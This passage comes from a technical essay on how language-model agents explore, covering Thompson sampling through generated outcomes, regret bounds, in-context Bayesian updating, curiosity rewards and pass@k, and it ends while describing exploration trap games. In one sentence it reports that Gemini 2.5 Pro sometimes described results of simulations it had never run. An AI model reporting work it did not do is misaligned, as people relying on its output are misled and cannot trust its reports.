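The first lucky draw for arm B raised the probability of the next reward from 33% to 50%, and the second raised it to 60%. Generated rows for an arm with few pulls therefore tend to be very good or very bad. If the gambler had pulled arm B a thousand times and a third of the pulls had paid, one more draw would hardly change the next probability, and nearly every generated row would average about a third.

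Over all possible completions, arm B beats arm A in 8.6% of cases, counting ties in favour of A. This is the probability that the gambler pulls arm B in round 5. If the real pull pays nothing, the probability of choosing B in round 6 falls to 2.0%, and if it pays 1, it rises to 22%. If thousands of rounds remained, the original record would give arm B a 20% chance of being pulled, which is also the posterior probability that arm B has the higher payout rate.

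The random draws are essential. If the algorithm always took the likelier value, as token sampling does at temperature zero, it would fill arm A's row with ones and arm B's with zeros, so it would never try arm B. Any temperature other than one would distort the result, because the draws have to follow the model's own probabilities.

### Why this is Thompson sampling

The proof is short. Suppose the sequence model's probabilities are correct. The probability of a whole table is the product of the probabilities of its entries, each conditional on the entries before it. Drawing the missing entries one at a time therefore produces a completed table with exactly the distribution that the true table has, given what the gambler has seen. It follows that

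P(the gambler pulls arm a) = P(a is best in the generated table) = P(a is best in the true table)

where all three probabilities are conditional on the history. Choosing each arm with the posterior probability that it is best is the defining property of Thompson sampling. The gambler gets there without writing down a prior or a posterior for any payout rate.

Generated tables can also support rules that do not choose at random. For a version of UCB, Cai and colleagues generate many tables each round and score each arm by a high quantile of its averages across them, so an arm whose averages vary widely gets a high score. With enough tables, the agent's choice would hardly change from one run to the next, even though random generation would still be used to measure the uncertainty.

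### How much regret the algorithm can incur

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct sequence model, Cai and colleagues prove that

average regret per round ≤ √(|A| ln |A| / 2T)

where |A| is the number of arms and T the number of rounds. With 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, the limit is √(10 × 2.303 / 2,000), or about 0.107 per round. With 100,000 rounds, it falls to 0.011. For comparison, if the payout rates of 10 arms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, pulling arms at random loses about 0.41 per round however long the game lasts. The guarantee is an average over the kinds of task that the sequence model describes, so regret can be higher in a particular game.

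The bound comes from earlier work by Russo and Van Roy, who showed that under Thompson sampling

(expected regret in a round)² ≤ (|A| / 2) × (expected information about which arm is best)

Thompson sampling can keep making choices with high expected regret only while they bring the gambler more of this information, and the amount to be gained is limited. With 10 arms, the total is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A round with an expected regret of 0.2 has to bring at least 0.008 nats, so a game of any length can have at most 288 such rounds on average.

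A sequence model that can read a description of each arm may do much better, because it can rule out most arms at the start. If an arm's prior probability of being the best is below 1/T, Thompson sampling will pull it less than once on average over T rounds. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, the basic bound on regret is 0.59 per round, but if the descriptions leave only 10 plausible arms, a refined bound gives 0.16.

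### When the sequence model is imperfect

In practice, the model's probabilities are only approximately right. Cai and colleagues measure the error by log-loss, which is the sum of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome) over all T outcomes of an arm. If L is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor, the bound becomes

average regret per round ≤ √(|A| ln |A| / 2T) + √(|A| L / 2)

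The proof shows that prediction errors do not compound, even though an agent with mistaken predictions also collects misleading data. It assumes that the arms are independent of one another and that the order of an arm's true outcomes does not matter. The agent's choices then change only the order in which it reveals the table's entries, and the total prediction error over the full table is the same in any order. This total is |A| × L, so L enters the bound only through a single added term.

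The added term does not shrink as the game gets longer, and a small excess loss can make it large. With 10 arms, an excess loss of 0.001 nats adds 0.07 to the limit. At 0.2 nats, which is an average of 0.0002 nats per outcome over 1,000 outcomes, the term reaches 1. That is the largest regret possible, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Real regret may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem guarantees little unless the model's excess loss is very small. Wen and colleagues had proved a similar-looking bound, but according to Cai and colleagues it covers only binary outcomes and limits a kind of error that ordinary training does not clearly reduce.

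Some lasting penalty for a faulty model is unavoidable. In an example by Cai and colleagues, "safe" arms pay half the time, and each "risky" arm is equally likely to be a good one that pays three quarters of the time or a bad one that pays one quarter of the time. A faulty model gives the good case a probability of 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. With 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling with this model has at most a 1% chance of ever pulling a risky arm. If one of them is good, the gambler loses 0.25 in nearly every round and never sees the data that would correct the model.

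### One generated outcome is not enough

As a shortcut, several published methods generate a single outcome for each arm and pull the arm with the highest one. But a single outcome varies with both the arm's own randomness and the gambler's ignorance, and the two effects cannot be told apart.

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, show the problem with a normal distribution. Let σ² be the variance that comes from not knowing an arm's average reward, and τ² the variance of individual rewards around that average. Then

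variance of one generated reward = σ² + τ²

variance of the average of m rewards generated in sequence = σ² + τ²/m

If σ² is 0.04 and τ² is 1, a single generated reward has a variance of 1.04. Learning the arm's average exactly would reduce this only to 1.00, so the gambler would behave almost as before. The average of 500 generated rewards has a variance of 0.042, nearly all of which comes from uncertainty about the arm's average. In bandits and in active learning, where the learner chooses which data to collect, Mittal and colleagues found that generating many steps consistently worked better than generating one.

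The difference shows in a choice between arm A, which has paid out 60 times in 100 pulls, and arm B, which has paid out half the time. The table gives the probability of choosing arm B when its record is short and when it is long. All the probabilities use the same formula as the sequence model, with ties broken at random.

| What the gambler generates for each arm | B has paid 1 of 2 | B has paid 100 of 200 |
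|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 45% | 45% |
| Many outcomes, each independent of the others | about 0% | about 0% |
| Many outcomes, each depending on the ones before | 36% | 5% |

Sampling a single outcome for each arm gives the same probability of choosing arm B under both records, so it adds only undirected randomness. The gambler would keep choosing arm B in 45% of rounds even after learning both rates exactly. With true rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the gambler would earn on average 45 fewer units per thousand rounds than by always choosing arm A, so regret would grow linearly.

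Independent draws have the opposite problem. Their average converges to the model's current estimate for the arm, so the gambler always picks the arm with the highest estimate and never explores.

Cai and colleagues compared these methods using the same trained network in simulated bandits. Generating one outcome led to linear regret. Averaging independent outcomes behaved like the greedy rule, which also did poorly in the long run. Generating outcomes in sequence had the lowest regret. They point out that earlier work tested the one-outcome method on problems with almost no randomness in the rewards, where one outcome reveals nearly as much as a long average.

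An ordinary language-model agent can make the same mistake. If it imagines in its written reasoning how one attempt with each tool would turn out, and then picks the tool with the better imagined result, it is using the one-outcome method.

### Tests on news articles

In their main simulation, Cai and colleagues trained a small network on the outcomes of 2,500 arms and then tested it on new bandits with 10 arms each. They did not give it the distribution of payout rates, but its regret was close to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior.

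Their second test used about 11,000 news articles from a Microsoft dataset. In each run, the agent had 10 articles from outside the training data and chose which one to show each simulated reader. The sequence model processed the headlines with DistilBERT, a small language model, and predicted clicks. The researchers shifted the click rates to centre on one half to speed up learning.

The versions that read headlines had the lowest regret, but they were only modestly better than standard Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, which ignored the headlines and needed no training. The test shows that the method works with a language model inside it, but not that the language model helps much.

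The generated outcomes also gave accurate estimates of uncertainty. Ranges built from them contained an article's true click rate about as often as intended. An ensemble of 50 networks, a common way to measure a model's uncertainty, did extremely badly on the same test. Cai and colleagues suggest that the ensemble measured uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with similar headlines. The agent needed to know how far a particular article might depart from that average.

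The main drawback is the amount of computation. The researchers generated 500 outcomes for each article instead of completing the whole table, but that still meant 5,000 outcomes per decision. Regret was about the same as with a complete table, and generating more outcomes gave almost no further improvement.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extended the method to cases where the best choice differs from one reader to the next. Their agent generates future readers as well as missing clicks. It then fits a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an article to each type of reader, to the completed table, and shows the current reader the article that the policy picks. With a perfect model, the bound has a similar form:

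average regret per round ≤ √(|A| H / 2T)

Here H measures the uncertainty about which articles the best policy would show these readers, given the article texts. An imperfect model again adds a term that does not shrink as T grows.

In tests with 10 arms and 500 rounds, Zhang and colleagues also ran the same trained network with greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax choice. All three had clearly more regret than the generative method. Since the network was the same, the difference came from how the agents used the network's predictions. The softmax and generative agents both chose at random, but only the generative agent's randomness depended on how much it had left to learn.

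### Sampling the action directly

An agent can also do Thompson sampling by drawing a single action, if its model has had the right training. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) simulated many bandits, each with five arms whose average rewards were set at random. For each bandit, they produced records of up to 500 pulls and labelled each record with the best arm, which they knew from the simulation. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the label from the record, and called the result a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT).

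Bandits with different best arms can produce the same record. For example, a record might show 600 rewards in 1,000 pulls of arm 1, 400 in 1,000 of arm 2, and 2 in 5 of arm 3. If all payout rates were equally likely at the start, arm 3 has an 18% chance of being the best arm. A network trained to predict the best arm minimises its average log-loss by giving arm 3 that probability. Its output is then the posterior probability that each arm is best. Drawing an arm from that output is Thompson sampling, even though the training has no explicit exploration objective.

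Here, temperature determines how often the agent would choose arm 3: 18% of the time at temperature 1, 5% at 0.5, 32% at 2, and never at zero. Lee and colleagues used temperature 1 when their agent faced a new bandit, and its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. They used temperature zero when the agent had to make a single choice from a fixed record, with no chance to learn more, so it took the most likely arm.

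The same training also worked in some tasks with several steps. In a dark room of 10 by 10 squares, the agent had to find a goal it could not see and got a reward only for reaching the goal. On 20 goal positions not in the training data, it found the goal faster on average than a transformer trained to imitate another program's learning history.

The proof for such tasks also addresses the worry about an agent that changes its hypothesis at every step. It requires the network to take into account its earlier moves in the episode and treat them as moves the best policy would have made. Suppose the diver with the chest already knows which buttons move right. The network would draw "right" for the first move half the time, because there is treasure in half the cases. It would then treat that move as evidence of treasure and go right again with certainty. The first random draw would therefore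 determine the rest of the dive, and the diver would reach the chest on half the attempts. The networks in the experiments used a simpler form of training without this feature, so the proof does not fully cover them.

Cai and colleagues compared this approach with their own, using nearly identical networks. The two approaches performed similarly with training data on 2,500 arms, but with only 25 arms, predicting outcomes worked much better than predicting the best arm. They suggest that a label naming the best arm carries less information than the rewards, which also show how much better that arm is.

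### Why an ordinary agent has no such guarantee

The equivalence between the DPT and Thompson sampling depends on the training labels. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the probability of "pull arm B" after a record of pulls estimates how often similar text would continue that way. This estimate can be very different from the probability that arm B is best. If every writer in the training data played the arm with the higher average, a perfectly trained model would do the same and never explore. Later training on feedback changes the probabilities, but it usually rewards good answers without requiring each answer's probability to match the chance that it is best.

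Lee and colleagues assume that the network fits its training distribution exactly, and that whoever chose the actions in the training records knew only what the record shows. The second assumption matters because an informed person's choices are themselves evidence. If an expert keeps pulling arm B, arm B is probably good, whatever its rewards so far. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on records with many expert choices, it behaved cautiously, like a rule that penalises uncertain arms.

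People often write down their choices without the knowledge behind them. A programmer's log may show one command and no failed alternatives because the programmer already knew what would work. A model trained on such text may learn to treat the fact that it took an action as evidence that the action was good, and so repeat it. Lee and colleagues do not test whether this happens, and they leave open what their results imply for models trained to follow instructions.

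Sampling a single action works as Thompson sampling only if the language model gives each action a probability that matches the chance that it is best. Generating outcomes requires only accurate forecasts, which are closer to what the model learned to make, but the agent then needs additional software to complete the table and choose an action from it. An agent could get its forecasts by prompting an existing language model, though Cai and colleagues trained their sequence models on past outcomes for all their experiments. The key requirement in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) is that the order of past outcomes should not affect the model's forecasts. Cai and colleagues require only that order not matter for the true outcomes, provided that the model's forecasts are accurate.

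### Does Thompson sampling act to learn?

Amayuelas and colleagues describe a curious agent as one that chooses actions "because their outcomes are expected to be informative". Thompson sampling doesn't estimate how informative an outcome will be, yet its regret is low, and the bound shows that the choices that add to its regret also bring information. It is therefore a useful test case for what "exploration" should mean.

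To pass their proposed test, an agent must prefer the more informative of two equally good actions. Suppose a gambler knows that arm A pays exactly half the time. The table shows how often Thompson sampling with a uniform prior chooses arm B, depending on B's expected payout and how much the gambler knows about B.

| Expected payout of arm B | B has 0 to 3 pulls | B has many thousands of pulls |
|---|---|---|
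| 0.4 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 100% |

In the middle row, the two arms have equal value and only pulling the little-known arm B would provide useful information, but Thompson sampling shows no preference for it. UCB would choose arm B every time. In the other rows, uncertainty brings the probabilities closer to 50%, which makes Thompson sampling more likely to choose arm B when it looks worse and less likely when it looks better. However, when two arms have the same average and both trail the leader, Thompson sampling strongly prefers the one with fewer pulls, because only that one could still turn out to be the best. Thompson sampling is always epistemic exploration because its choice probabilities come from the posterior, but it favours uncertain options only in some situations.

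Calculating the value of information can make a large difference. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that does so. In each round, it sets the probabilities of the actions to minimise

(expected regret)² / (expected information about which action is best)

Suppose one of 1,000 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, and a button gives no reward but shows which arm is the good one. Thompson sampling never presses the button, because the button is not the best action in any environment it might draw. It tries the arms one by one, with an average of 499.5 unrewarded pulls before it finds the good one. Russo and Van Roy's rule presses the button first and loses only one unit of reward. Their rule also had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB in simulations of ordinary bandits, where both are known to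 work well, but it can require a lot of computation when there are many actions.

An agent working on a codebase can often take actions that only provide information. Reading a log file, for example, does not fix a bug, but it may show which of many possible fixes is right. An agent that only sampled from its guesses about the best fix would try the fixes one after another without reading the log first. Thompson sampling over complete plans could avoid this if some plan that might be the best one started with reading the log.

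A definition of exploration that required the agent to score actions by how much it expects to learn from them would therefore exclude one of the most successful exploration methods known. The requirement is easier to defend as a definition of curiosity, since it picks out the agents that would press the button.

However, Amayuelas and colleagues make a stronger claim about models that learn in context. They argue that these models fail to choose actions that would help them learn and fail to retain what they learn, and that these failures cannot "be closed by prompting or sampling differently". Cai and colleagues provide a counterexample to the part about choosing actions. Their network's weights stay fixed during the task, and the agent explores at random forever when it generates one outcome per arm, but its exploration follows its uncertainty when it generates long sequences from the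 same network. Cai and colleagues add that generated outcomes can also supply the information estimates for Russo and Van Roy's rule, which would meet even the strict form of the requirement. Amayuelas and colleagues could reply that the software that completes the table and selects the action is a new component, but it fits their own formula for agents that merely sample, in which a fixed procedure turns the model's probabilities into actions.

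## The case that exploration happens in context, without sampling

UCB1 explores without random draws because its choices change as its record of pulls grows. A language-model agent that always picks the most likely token could explore the same way if its prompt contained such a record.

### Exploring without chance

For any random strategy in a bandit, some deterministic strategy earns at least as much on average. Suppose a gambler writes down, before the game starts, every random number that Thompson sampling will need. With the list fixed, the record of pulls determines every choice. Thompson sampling's average winnings are the average over all possible lists, so at least one list earns at least that much on average, and the gambler could use it every time.

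The argument concerns average results across the environments the gambler considers possible. It does not cover cases where an opponent can predict the gambler's moves, or where a thousand copies of an agent share one record and would all make the same choice. Randomness also gives some protection against a faulty rule. A deterministic agent that wrongly dismisses a good action may never try it, but one that picks it at random 5% of the time has a 92% chance of trying it within 50 rounds.

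Scientists can also choose experiments by a deterministic rule. As Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the standard Bayesian approach is to run the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The formula matches the disagreement score of Shyam and colleagues, with hypotheses in place of trained models. If eight hypotheses are equally likely, a test that comes out positive for exactly four of them has an expected gain of one bit. A test that comes out positive for only one has an expected gain of 0.54 bits, and a test whose result is random under every hypothesis has none. The scientist therefore runs the test that splits the hypotheses evenly, and three such tests identify the true hypothesis.

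A language model can explore at temperature zero only if its most likely action is the exploratory one. Probabilities that reflect uncertainty are not enough. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues, for example, gives each arm the probability that it is the best, so at temperature zero it picks the arm that currently looks best. A model whose logits resembled UCB1's scores could still choose an arm it had rarely tried. Experiments at temperature zero can therefore isolate exploration that doesn't depend on sampling.

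### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

Any such model has to learn from the prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose a way this can happen. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to learn from examples.

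Their explanation starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts the next word well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

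p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The weights are a posterior, and they can change quickly. Suppose two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", are equally likely at first, and each example in the prompt is four times as likely under the nationality concept. The odds in favour of the nationality concept are 4 to 1 after one example and 64 to 1 after three, a probability of 98.5%.

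A list of examples is an unusual text, because a real biography would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top prediction still approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of random process, generates the training documents. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, networks learned in context, and the hidden concepts in the training documents were crucial. Larger networks also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory does not explain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from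 such toy domains to large models.

For an agent, the hidden concept could be a fact about the environment, such as how often an arm gives a reward. It could also be the strategy behind the choices in the record. If the prompt shows someone trying every option once before repeating any, a model might continue in the same way and so explore systematically. Xie and colleagues studied predictions, not choices, so their work doesn't show whether models do this.

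### Testing the updates

If a model updates in a Bayesian way, data it imagines should not shift its forecast on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For example, if an arm has been pulled once without paying, the model might forecast a 1/3 chance that the next pull pays. If it imagines that the next pull pays, its forecast rises to 1/2, and if it imagines that the pull doesn't pay, its forecast falls to 1/4. The average is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3. If the forecast moved to 60% or 30% instead, the average would rise to 40% without any new evidence.

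*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the danger with a drug trial. A company with results for 50 of 100 patients has a language model generate the rest to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the martingale property fails, the forecast can depend on which missing patient the model fills in first. Falck and colleagues call such shifts "introspective hallucinations". They matter for exploration because Cai and colleagues measure ignorance by how much the generated data varies across completed tables, and that variation has a clear meaning only if the forecasts are coherent.

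In one test, Falck and colleagues gave models 50 results from a biased coin and had them generate more results. When the models generated 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from what is expected of a Bayesian forecaster, even over shorter sequences.

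Uncertainty fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as the record grew, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Early overconfidence is especially harmful to exploration because it makes an option's value look settled after a few tries.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models break the exact Bayesian rules but measure how much worse their forecasts are as a result. After 256 coin-type results, slightly smoothed forecasts from two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse per prediction than ideal Bayesian forecasts. The models were also closer to a Bayesian forecaster than to one that repeats the observed frequencies. The difference was largest after few observations, when it matters most for exploration, because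 a forecaster that repeats frequencies becomes certain of heads after a single head.

A small forecasting loss can still be too large for the theory of exploration. A loss of 0.020 bits is about 0.014 nats per outcome. In the game with 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound of Cai and colleagues gives no guarantee once the loss reaches 0.0002 nats per outcome, about 70 times less.

A model's own output can also change its forecasts. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had a Llama 3.1 model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one prompt. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On a test of common sense, these answers were 50% accurate, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. Starting the list with five answers drawn separately brought accuracy back to 78% and removed most of the drift. Kim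 and colleagues note that coherence is necessary for Bayesian updating but does not make the probabilities accurate.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same property to written reasoning by checking whether a model's initial opinion predicts how it will revise that opinion. A Bayesian reasoner's initial opinion would not predict its revisions. An agent that becomes more confident in its first guess as it reasons, whatever the evidence, has less reason to test alternatives.

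Filbry and colleagues found that written reasoning can make a model's belief updates much more accurate. They tested models on a version of Twenty Questions about animals and on a synthetic laboratory task, in which a model has to identify one of eight invented protein classes using six possible experiments. The laboratory prompt contained all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. When five recent open models had to state their beliefs without reasoning first, those beliefs soon diverged from the correct posterior. A Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments ended with a probability for the true answer over 30 percentage points higher than any of the models' probabilities.

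With reasoning switched on, the models came close to the exact posterior in the laboratory task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and also matched the Bayesian agent. Reasoning models usually sample their tokens, but the correct posterior in these tasks is calculated, so random variation in the wording does not contribute to it.

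### Rewarding an agent for what it learns in context

An agent that updates accurately on its observations still needs a way to choose what to observe next. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) links updating to that choice with two networks, a predictor and a policy. The predictor is trained in advance to forecast observations in many versions of an environment, and its weights then stay fixed. The policy chooses the actions and is trained on a reward computed from the predictor's forecasts. Older methods had to retrain a world model to measure learning progress, whereas this predictor only needs a longer record as input.

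The ideal reward is information gain about the unknown properties θ of the environment, written I(sₜ; θ | hₜ) for a new observation sₜ and a record hₜ. The simplest reward to compute is surprise, which is high when the predictor gave the observation a low probability. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that

expected surprise = information gain + aleatoric entropy

The second term causes the noisy-TV problem. The first toss of either coin brings one bit of surprise, but that surprise is all information for the one-sided coin and all noise for the fair one.

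They therefore consider two rewards that compare forecasts. *Same-observation gain* measures how much better the predictor would forecast an observation if it had already seen that observation, which is a form of learning progress. *Later-observation gain*, their own proposal, measures how much better the predictor forecasts the rest of the episode when the observation is in the record than when it is masked.

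#### Why no such reward is exact in general

In many environments, an action changes the situation in which the agent acts next. Later-observation gain then includes the benefit of knowing the current situation, as well as any learning about the environment. For example, someone with a complete map of a building learns nothing about its layout from seeing which room they are in, but they can predict the next room better. Same-observation gain is a problem for a different reason. It requires applying new knowledge to the previous situation, but adding an observation to the record also moves the predictor on to the next situation.

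Elmoznino and colleagues prove more broadly that no formula using a finite number of the predictor's probabilities equals information gain, on average, in every such environment. Their proof uses a system with two states, such as a light that is on or off. At each step, the light switches with a fixed but unknown probability below one half.

In a simplified version, light A switches with a probability of 25%, while light B's probability is either 1% or 49%, with both equally likely. The predictor gives each light a 25% chance of switching at the next step. Watching light A reveals nothing about its switching probability, which is already known, but watching light B for one step gives an average of 0.27 bits of information about its probability. A reward based only on the one-step forecast would be the same for both lights.

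Longer forecasts distinguish these two lights, because the chance of two switches in a row is about 6% for A and 12% for B. But for any forecast length, another pair of lights has identical forecasts up to that length and different information gains. If θ is the switching probability, a forecast of n steps depends only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. The amount of noise in a light's behaviour depends on more than these averages, so forecasts of finite length cannot fully separate noise from ignorance of θ.

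The theorem rules out an exact match but doesn't give a minimum size for the error. For example, one light's probability of switching might be equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Another's might be 5%, 20% or 35%, with chances of 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. All forecasts of up to three steps are the same for both lights, and the information gained at each of those steps differs by only 0.003 bits.

The theorem also matters less for an agent that explores only to earn more reward. If two environments produce the same observations with the same probabilities whatever the agent does during its episode, then each strategy earns the same average reward in both, so the agent loses no reward by treating them alike.

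#### Where the rewards work

The position is better when an action's result depends on the unknown environment but not on a changing state. Bandits are like this, and so are laboratory tests that each use a fresh sample. In these settings, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, on average,

later-observation gain ≤ information gain ≤ same-observation gain

Later-observation gain is too low because it excludes anything that later observations would have revealed anyway. This error shrinks to zero as the remaining episode gets longer. Same-observation gain is too high, and its error shrinks to zero only as the agent runs out of things to learn.

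The table shows the average reward for the first pull of an arm, if all payout rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 1.000 |
| Same-observation gain | 0.415 |
| Information gain | 0.279 |
| Later-observation gain, 99 pulls to come | 0.272 |
| Later-observation gain, 9 pulls to come | 0.218 |
| Later-observation gain, 1 pull to come | 0.082 |

If the arm gives a reward half the time, surprise stays at about one bit per pull indefinitely, while the other measures fall towards zero.

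#### The experiments

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments of this kind. In one, the agent took 26 measurements of an unknown function over a square checkerboard where half the tiles gave very noisy readings. Policies trained on either gain reward did as well as one trained directly on the final test score. The policy trained on surprise concentrated its measurements on the noisy tiles and did worse than measuring at random. Its test score fell during training while its reward rose.

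The noisy tiles were in the same places in every episode, so a policy could memorise them during training. The second environment was the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the agent had eight guesses to find one of 279,936 codes. In the noisy version, one colour, unknown to the agent, was replaced by a random colour whenever the agent guessed it. This noise was harder to memorise because the affected colour changed from game to game. Training on surprise worked nearly perfectly in the ordinary game but did worse than random guessing in the noisy one, while both gain rewards still worked well. The pattern was similar in the third environment, where the agent had five steps to discover how potions transform 108 kinds of stone.

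These experiments show that in-context forecasts can train a policy to seek information and avoid noise, but not that an ordinary language model does so. The predictors were transformers trained separately for each environment, and a different network chose the actions. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, and that a predictor trained on random actions may forecast badly once a policy starts choosing informative ones. The gain rewards are partly protected from such errors, because any error common to the two forecasts cancels out.

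### Acting to learn, and remembering

Amayuelas and colleagues object that in-context learning improves an agent's predictions but doesn't guide its actions. Those depend, they say, on the task reward, the retrieved examples and how the model responds to a longer prompt. A gambler who always picks the option with the highest expected payoff never explores, even with perfect Bayesian forecasts, so accurate updating isn't evidence of exploration.

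In a language-model agent, the same network takes the record of past trials as input and proposes the next action. If the network favours options with few trials as the record in its prompt grows, the agent explores without a separate exploration component.

Amayuelas and colleagues cite Elmoznino and colleagues' work as a step towards acting to learn, but add that it works only when actions do not change the environment. That restriction is stronger than the results support. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that their rewards are inexact when actions do change the environment, but they ran no experiments in such environments. They still regard later-observation gain as the best approximation available.

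The other objection is that an agent loses whatever it learned in context when the observations leave the prompt. Filbry and colleagues found that a model's coherence depends on a shared prompt. A model's probabilities for related events usually contradicted one another when collected in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

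The usual definition of exploration does not require permanent memory, though. If someone erased UCB1's pull counts, its earlier pulls would still count as exploration. Regret likewise measures the reward lost during the game, regardless of what the gambler remembers afterwards.

Forgetting becomes a problem when a task's history no longer fits in the prompt. In a bandit with ten arms that give a reward of 1 or 0, the agent could avoid most of this problem by keeping a note of twenty numbers, a success count and a pull count for each arm. What an agent has learned about a large codebase is much harder to summarise. Elmoznino and colleagues add that in-context learning brings smaller improvements as the prompt grows, and suggest that agents may need occasional weight updates to keep what they learn over long periods.

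## The case that varied attempts are enough in practice

An engineer who needs a faster program may not care whether the agent that found it was exploring in any strict sense. If the agent can write a hundred versions overnight and a test suite can pick out the ones that work, the engineer gets the program either way. The practical concerns are how many attempts a solution takes and how much each one costs.

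### How far repetition goes

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@500 of 99.3%. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and compute the chance that k answers picked from the n include a correct one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use this estimate:

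pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 10 and k = 3, the result is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% straight into the first formula would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores at large k. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% at k = 1, but it scores 99.9% at k = 10. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that extra attempts add little when the correct answer is already the model's top choice. They help on problems that the model rarely solves.

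If each attempt has probability p of success, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so the lowest practical success rate depends on the price of an attempt. At one cent per attempt, a success costs $1 on average when p is 1% and $10,000 when p is one in a million.

A high pass@k also helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. In practice, builders use best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest score, so the result is only as good as the scoring. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a check accepts all of its right answers and 1% of its wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, however many the model writes. Unit tests for code are hard to pass by luck, but in mathematics a faulty derivation can end in the right number.

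Token sampling is essential to this method, because at temperature zero a hundred attempts would give nearly the same answer each time. The randomness is still undirected. No attempt uses the results of earlier ones, so the hundredth has the same chance of success as the first.

### Three games with traps

An agent that sees the result of each attempt could do better than blind repetition. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do so in three games. The player has a fixed number of queries, and the full history stays in the prompt. The score is the best value found, as a fraction of the highest possible value. Each game contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find early.

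In HillSearch, the player looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The curve has seven decoy hills of height up to 5 and one "needle" of height 20. The needle is above half its height on less than 2% of the interval.

In TreeSearch, every node of a tree has a hidden reward, and the player may query only neighbours of nodes already queried. Six branches leave the root, and each splits into five paths. On the three trap branches, the first node is worth 2, the next six steps add 1 each, and the value then rises slowly to about 16 over a long path. On the three good branches, the first node is worth 1, but each further step adds 4, up to 45 at the twelfth node. Trap branches look better only at the first node, because the second is worth 3 on a trap branch and 5 on a good one. A player could query two nodes on every branch, using 12 queries, and then reach the maximum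 with ten more.

In MaxSatSearch, the player sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions the setting meets. Eighty of these are copies of one "gold" condition, which requires particular positions for four switches. The other 40 conditions involve only the remaining switches, so they provide no information about those four. A random setting meets the gold condition one time in 16, and a player who never meets it scores at most 0.33.

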